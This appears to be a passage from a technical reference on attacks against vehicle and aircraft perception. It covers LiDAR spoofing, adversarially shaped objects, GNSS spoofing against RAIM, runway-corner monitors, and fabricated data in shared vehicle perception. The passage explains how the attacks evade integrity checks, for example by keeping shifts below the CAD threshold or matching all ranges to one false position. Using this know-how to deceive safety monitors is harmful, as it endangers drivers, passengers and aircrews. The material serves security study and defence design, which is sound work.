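Hallyburton's team used the KITTI recordings to simulate more than 75 million attacks on seven programs. Nearly all cars between 15 and 40 metres away were "attackable", meaning that at least one tested combination of distance and number of points produced a false car. An attacker who has to choose a combination in advance would succeed less often. The smallest number of points that worked was below 20 on average for nearly all the programs.

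The attack also made real cars disappear from the output. At 35 metres, it could do this to half of all cars with every program except one.

CARLO detected almost none of the false cars, and 99.76% to 100% of the attacks that had fooled the fusion programs still worked with it running. It failed because the real car in front blocks the laser, so few pulses can pass through the fake car behind it and show that the space is empty. Shadow-Catcher did somewhat better, but it also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects in tests with the fusion programs, which makes it unusable in this form.

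A fake car can affect driving only if the tracker accepts it over several frames. In a simulated junction, Hallyburton's team added false points ten times in two seconds, each time closer to the victim vehicle. The tracker accepted eight of the ten resulting detections and predicted a collision in just over a second. In a simulated motorway scene, adding false points five times in one second made the car ahead appear to pull away, which could cause the victim to speed up and get too close. Recorded simulator data with false points in front of a real car triggered emergency braking in Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system.

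The physical evidence is more limited. The team placed a real laser behind a target car and used it to move a cluster of false points smoothly toward and away from the LiDAR. They then repeated this with the target car moving. The LiDAR and the attacking laser stayed still in both tests, so the study did not include an attack on a moving victim.

A stricter pose check might catch many of these errors, because distance and apparent size have to agree. If a car 1.8 metres wide is 25 metres away but the false points put it at 32 metres, its box in the image implies a width of 2.3 metres, which is implausible for a car. A shift of three metres would imply a width of only 2.0 metres and could pass. Road signs come in standard sizes, so the check could be tighter for them. If a sign's width were known to within 5%, the check could detect an error of about 1.25 metres at a distance of 25 metres.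 Lowe's limit on scale is far too loose for this, since a factor of 1.41 would allow a sign at 25 metres to be measured at 35.

These figures are calculations made for this reference, and Hallyburton's team did not test such a check. A second camera would also help. With the camera pair described above, moving an object from 25 to 32 metres changes the difference between its two image positions by about three pixels, which is much easier to measure than the relief on a distant pedestrian.

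### One object that deceives both sensors

The frustum attack uses a laser and leaves the camera image untouched. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors with a single printed object. Changing an object's shape alters both the laser echoes and the way light falls on the surface, whereas a sticker changes its colours but hardly affects the echoes. The team adjusted the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone one metre tall, until neither sensor's network detected them. The changes moved surface points by an average of only about 3.4 centimetres. Designing them required full knowledge of the networks, and random changes of a similar size succeeded in only 8% of tests.

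| Test | Sensors | Movement and distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects added to KITTI recordings | Camera and LiDAR | Single frames, 7 metres | Both networks missed the object in 91% to 100% of scenes |
| Printed cube, 75 centimetres wide, on a road | LiDAR only | Moving vehicle | The network missed it in 107 of 108 frames |
| Printed miniature cone | Camera and LiDAR | Stationary, equivalent to 3 to 3.5 metres | Both networks missed it at 18 of 20 positions |
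| Simulated cone on a road | Camera and LiDAR | Simulated car at 30 km/h | The car hit it in all 100 runs |

Tests with ordinary objects confirm that the shapes caused the failures. The LiDAR network detected a plain box in 84 of 99 frames, at least one network detected an ordinary miniature cone at 19 of 20 positions, and the simulated car never hit an ordinary cone. But no trial combined a full-size object, both sensors and a moving vehicle, because the team lost access to its test car. The results also cover only systems that combine the two networks' outputs by fixed rules.

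Cao's team tried several general defences. Smoothing the sensor data worked best, but it reduced the attack's success rate only to 66%, and the team expects adaptive attacks to defeat it. Retraining the camera network on altered objects reduced the rate to 69%.

A camera and a LiDAR provide independent evidence against a laser attack, which reaches only one of them, but not against an object whose shape affects both. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists the fragility of combining sensors in this way among the field's overlooked problems.

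The altered cone really is where its laser echoes place it, unlike a phantom, and both sensors record it. The error arises when the networks fail to detect an object in the data. A check that bypassed object detection and treated any solid group of laser points in the lane as an obstacle might therefore catch the cone. However, the car would then also brake for harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag.

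## Checks between separate receivers: satellite positioning, runway landing and vehicles that share data

A reshaped traffic cone can deceive a camera and a LiDAR together because both sensors observe the same object. Other systems combine measurements from sources that are far apart, such as satellites or the sensors of several cars. These systems still need a rule for deciding whether the measurements agree. Satellite receivers use one much like SIFT's: they fit one position to all their measurements, then check how closely the measurements match it.

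### The residual test in satellite navigation

A satellite receiver times each satellite's signal and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a range. The receiver's clock is slightly wrong, which adds the same error to every range. There are four unknowns, three for position and one for the clock, so four satellites give an exact solution but no extra measurement to check it against, as with three matches in SIFT's affine fit.

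Aircraft receivers use extra satellites for a check called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, describe it with a linear model:

z = H · x + v + f

Here z lists the measured ranges, minus the ranges expected at a rough first position. The corrections to that position and to the clock make up x, and H records how much each range changes with each correction. The other two terms are ordinary noise, v, and faults, f. The receiver finds the least-squares answer, x̂, with the same formula that SIFT uses, then calculates the residual r, the part of the measurements that this answer doesn't explain:

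r = z − H · x̂

The receiver divides each residual by the usual size of the noise, squares the results and adds them up. Without a fault, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each satellite beyond the fourth. RAIM raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold that noise alone would rarely reach.

With five satellites, the receiver can detect a false range but can't identify it, because leaving out any one satellite leaves four ranges, and four ranges always fit exactly. With six, the receiver can identify the false range, because the remaining five agree only when that one is left out.

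### One false range and four consistent ones

A simplified example, made up for this reference, shows what the test can detect. Suppose the world is flat and four distant satellites lie to the east, west, north and south. The receiver has three unknowns, its two coordinates and its clock error, so the fourth satellite is spare. In reality there are four unknowns and the fifth satellite is spare. Moving the receiver east shortens the eastern range and lengthens the western one by the same amount, so their sum changes only with the clock error. The same is true of the northern and southern ranges. The two sums must therefore be equal after the expected ranges are subtracted from the measured ones.

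The table shows the error in each range, in metres, ignoring noise.

| Case | East | West | North | South | East + west | North + south | Error in the calculated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false range | +40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 m west |
| Four consistent false ranges | −1,000 | +1,000 | −500 | +500 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 m east and 500 m north |

In the first case, least squares spreads the disagreement evenly across the ranges, leaving a residual of 10 metres on each. If noise is typically 3 metres, the test sum is 4 × 10²/3² ≈ 44. A threshold of 19.5 would give one false alarm in 100,000 checks, so RAIM raises the alarm, but the receiver can't identify the false range because all four residuals are the same size. A single range error below about 27 metres would usually pass, but it would move the position by no more than about 13 metres.

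In the second case, every residual is zero but the position is wrong by more than a kilometre, so no threshold on the residuals would detect the error. Bruvik and colleagues explain that the fit absorbs any fault that looks like a change of position. The error therefore has no finite bound unless the designer limits which faults can occur.

An attacker doesn't need to falsify every range. A false position has three coordinates, and with the clock error that makes four numbers, which the attacker can usually choose to agree with any three genuine ranges. By this count, falsifying five of eight ranges would be enough to pass the test.

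One transmitter can imitate all the satellites. The extra distance its signals travel to the aircraft is the same for every signal, so the receiver treats it as a clock error. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know where the aircraft is. Eight imitated signals from one antenna all arrive through a single channel, so they don't provide eight separate measurements as genuine satellites would.

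### Spoofing of civil aircraft since 2023

Satellite navigation has faced real attackers for far longer than the other systems covered here. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from an association of air traffic control providers, dates the rise in incidents to August 2023. Armed forces in conflict zones use false signals against drones and missiles, and these signals unintentionally affect airliners flying over or near the zones.

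Counts of the incidents differ. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024), an industry group, reported that spoofing affected an average of 1,500 flights a day, up from 300 in the first half of 2024. CANSO reports more than 3,000 incidents a day for August 2024, but includes jamming, which blocks signals without replacing them. A separate count, quoted in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Electronic Warfare* (2024), rose from a few dozen flights a day in February to more than 1,100 in August. In July 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), revised its bulletin on the subject and described the incidents as becoming more severe and sophisticated.

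These figures count affected flights but not RAIM alarms, so they can't provide a detection rate. False terrain alarms suggest that some false positions got past earlier checks, because terrain alarms compare the aircraft's position with a stored map. The Wall Street Journal (2024) describes a spoofed Boeing 777 whose crew received a "pull up" alarm at 32,000 feet, far above any ground. By July 2024, EASA had cases of pilots who had reacted to such false warnings.

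According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), a receiver may retain false data after spoofing ends, and the terrain alarm doesn't work correctly even when genuine GPS returns. The workgroup called the number of false alerts astounding and warned that people were coming to accept the risk as normal.

This is a weaker test of RAIM than it appears, because the people sending the signals had no reason to study an airliner's checks. They also didn't need to, because signals that imitate a single false position agree with each other. Officials said in 2024 that spoofing had not caused major safety risks, since pilots are trained to navigate by other systems. Those systems are independent channels, at least where they don't take their position from GPS.

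### Runway corners instead of satellites

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, applied the residual test to a camera on a landing aircraft. The check works as follows:

1. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the image and estimates the likely error in each coordinate.
2. A program that knows the real positions of the corners finds the aircraft pose that fits them best, giving more weight to the more certain coordinates.
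3. It calculates where the corners should appear from that pose and compares these points with the network's.
4. It scales the differences by the estimated errors and applies a chi-squared test.

Four corners give eight coordinates and the pose has six unknowns, so the test has two degrees of freedom. The paper's pseudocode accepts poor fits and rejects good ones, but the text makes clear that the team intended the opposite.

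The team trained the network on 10,093 runway images and validated it on another 1,261. The version tested with the monitor placed the corners to within 0.8 pixels on average. On these images, the test sums closely followed the theoretical chi-squared curve, as expected when there is no fault.

Valentin's team created the faults by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 metres in every validation image, to imitate a mistake that a network might make naturally. The resulting test sums were clearly separate from the normal ones, because no aircraft pose could make a runway of the known size look like that. The paper gives no detection rate, and none of the faults was adversarial.

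Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the test weakens as the errors at different corners become correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. An attacker who shifted all four corners to match one false pose would therefore pass. An attacker might also make the network report larger uncertainties, which would make the test more lenient because it divides each difference by the network's own estimate of its error.

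The follow-up by Bruvik's team shows that an attacker who controls two of the four corners can evade the check. The two genuine corners supply four coordinates, too few to determine the six unknowns of the pose, so a range of false poses fits them. The attacker can choose one of these poses and put the other two corners where it requires. The 184-metre shift also moved two corners, but it didn't match any such pose. With four corners, the method can guarantee detection only for sufficiently large faults at a single corner.

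Bruvik's team also calculated how badly an undetected fault could mislead the aircraft. For each part of the pose, the bound, called a protection level, is

PL = g · λ + k · σ

where g is the pose error that the worst fault causes for each unit of residual, λ is the residual of the largest fault that the test might miss, and k · σ allows for ordinary noise. In a simulated approach one kilometre from the runway, four corners gave a bound of more than 400 metres on the distance to the runway. Thirty points along its edges reduced this to less than 26 metres.

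An external measurement of the aircraft's orientation also helped, cutting the bound at two kilometres from over 700 metres to under 140. Both remedies add evidence, but only the orientation measurement adds an independent channel. The calculation assumes that faults occur independently at each point, with a probability of one in 10,000. A painted or projected false runway would violate that assumption at every point.

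### Choosing which vehicles to trust

Cars can share sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. Some designs send raw laser points, and others send the final boxes around detected objects. A common compromise is to send feature maps, which are grids of numbers from partway through a neural network rather than features in SIFT's sense. The receiving car merges the maps and completes the detection. Any participant can send false data, and encryption doesn't prevent this if the sender is a legitimate member of the group.

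In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) propose ROBOSAC, a defence that adapts the random sampling of RANSAC. A car first detects objects with its own sensors, then adds data from a random group of other cars and detects objects again. If the two sets of bounding boxes are similar enough, it accepts the combined result. Otherwise, it tries another random group, and if it runs out of attempts, it uses only its own sensors.

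If a fraction η of the other cars are attackers and each group has s members, the chance of drawing at least one group without an attacker in N attempts is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − η)ˢ]ᴺ

With one attacker among five cars and groups of three, the formula gives a probability of just over 99% that at least one of seven attempts picks a group without the attacker. But the formula treats each member of a group as an independent draw from an unlimited number of cars. With only five cars, the chance that a group of three avoids the attacker is 40%, not the 51% used in the formula. The table compares the formula with an exact count made for this reference and with the success rates in the paper.

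| Attackers among five cars | Group size | Attempts allowed | Formula | Exact count | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 99% | 87% | 89% |
| 2 | 3 | 19 | 99% | 86% | 86% |

The exact count explains the two lower results well, so a designer with few cars should use it instead of the formula.

ROBOSAC doesn't need most of the other cars to be honest, unlike the majority rules for choosing a pose from feature matches. In tests with four attackers among five cars, it found the honest one within the allowed 21 attempts every time. It can do this because the receiving car checks each group against its own sensor data, which the attackers in these tests don't control.

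The tests used one simulated scene of 100 frames. Li's team measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. With one attacker and no defence, the score was 39.7, compared with 63.5 when the car worked alone. ROBOSAC raised it to 77.3, compared with 81.3 when none of the other five cars was an attacker. ROBOSAC also worked against a second type of attack, scoring 74.5 in a separate comparison. A network trained to resist only the first type scored 43.2 against the second.

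However, these attacks filled the scene with errors. The defence has to tolerate some disagreement, since cars share data to find objects they can't detect themselves. An attacker who adds or moves one car among many changes the overall comparison very little. Li and colleagues warn that attacks with subtle effects on the output might pass, though they knew of none at the time.

### False cars and empty road

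*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks on a single chosen spot. The attacker shares data with the group and alters its own data to add or remove a car there. If the group shares laser points, the attacker calculates where its laser beams would have hit the false object and moves the points there. The result can be consistent with the physics of a laser scan, including the shadow behind the object. CARLO, the check for empty space inside a detected car, did little better than guessing against one version of this attack.

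The team tested adding a car and removing one, each in 300 simulated scenes. Attacks on shared laser points added a car in 86.0% of scenes and removed one in 87.3%. For attacks on shared feature maps, the rates were 90.0% and 99.3%. The criterion for adding a car was generous, since any overlap between the false box and the intended place counted as success.

When cars shared only finished boxes, an attacker could add a box in 98.7% of scenes but remove one in only 0.3%, because an honest car's box stays in the combined list even if the attacker leaves it out of its own.

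Zhang's team also replayed the attacks on data from three real cars at a test site. Adding a false car made the Baidu Apollo driving system stop during a right turn, and removing a real one led to a collision in the replay.

Their defence, CAD, has each car share a simple map that marks the road around it as free, occupied or unknown. It raises an alarm if the merged maps show free road where the system has reported a car, or an occupied patch where the system has reported nothing. Free areas seen from another viewpoint are evidence that a reported car isn't there. An attacker can send a false map to match its false car, but it can't change what an honest car's laser recorded on the same patch of road.

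CAD detected between 81% and 84% of the targeted attacks. The paper's abstract gives a higher detection rate of 91.5%, with a false alarm rate of 3%. For fake pedestrians, which cover less road, the false alarm rate rose to 14.5%.

The check works only if at least one honest car observes the spot. In the simulated scenes, honest maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Detecting a conflict doesn't reveal which car sent false data, just as a receiver with only five satellites can detect a fault but not identify the faulty satellite. A vote among the cars can help only if most of them are honest.

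### Small shifts that add up

CAD ignores small conflicts because maps from honest vehicles never line up perfectly. In the setting a later study examined, the threshold for ignoring a conflict was about 2.7 square metres. By this report's calculation, moving a 4.5-metre-long car sideways by half a metre creates a conflict of about 2.25 square metres, which is below that threshold.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents PosePert, an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker alters its feature map so that a real car near the victim appears slightly out of place. Half a metre matters little in one frame, but driving software uses several frames to predict where a car is going. If the error grows from zero to half a metre over 0.2 seconds, the car seems to be drifting sideways at 2.5 metres per second. A two-second prediction then shifts the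 car's expected position by five metres, enough to place it in the victim's lane.

In a driving simulator, attacks of this kind made the victim brake on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs, cutting its speed by about half on average. In another test, the attacker shifted a stopped vehicle out of the victim's lane, which delayed braking dangerously in 4 of 10 runs. The effect was weaker on recordings from real vehicles, where the predicted path came within three metres of the victim in 7% to 11% of cases, compared with 19% to 50% in simulated recordings.

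The farther an attacker moves a car, the easier the attack is to detect. When PosePert moved cars by 0.5 to 2 metres in simulated data, CAD detected 47% to 73% of the attacks, but it detected 4.6% when the shift was less than half a metre. ROBOSAC detected no more than 5% of the attacks, as its designers had feared.

Honest cars also report the target's true position, so PosePert multiplies its false features by up to three to outweigh them. The team's defence, PoseGuard, checks for signs of this amplification. It selects objects that could affect the car's driving, keeps those whose position changes when the car adds shared data, and compares the cars' features around each one. Earlier defences compared whole feature maps, in which the altered part is less than 0.3% of the area.

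The table shows results, in percent, for shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres. An attack counted as successful if the reported box overlapped well with the attacker's intended one. The detection rates are for PoseGuard's final step alone, the comparison of features, with 5% false alarms allowed. The full attack also uses a small network to refine the false features.

| Data and merging network | Success without amplification | Detected | Success of full attack | Detected |
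|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, AttFusion | 41.7 | 9.3 | 75.0 | 96.0 |
| Simulated, V2VNet | 67.7 | 15.0 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| Simulated, CoBEVT | 62.0 | 10.0 | 93.3 | 98.0 |
| Real vehicles, AttFusion | 58.0 | 9.0 | 76.0 | 80.5 |

Zhang's team concludes that an attacker who avoids amplification escapes detection but can't move objects reliably. But if detection doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds, about 38% to 58% of the unamplified attacks would succeed unnoticed, compared with 1% to 15% of the full ones. An attacker who knows about PoseGuard would therefore leave out the amplification. Some of these successes may involve very little movement, though. A comparison attack that left the average overlap with the intended box almost unchanged still had a success rate of 9% to 19%.

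PoseGuard's high detection rates therefore apply mainly to attackers who don't account for it. The rates also depend more on the strength of the false features than on the false position. When the attacker tried to influence driving with shifts of no more than half a metre each, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated recordings and about half in real ones.

PosePert targets cars that the victim can usually detect with its own sensors. The victim could use shared data only for objects hidden from those sensors, but Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a reliable way to do this without missing some of the hidden objects.
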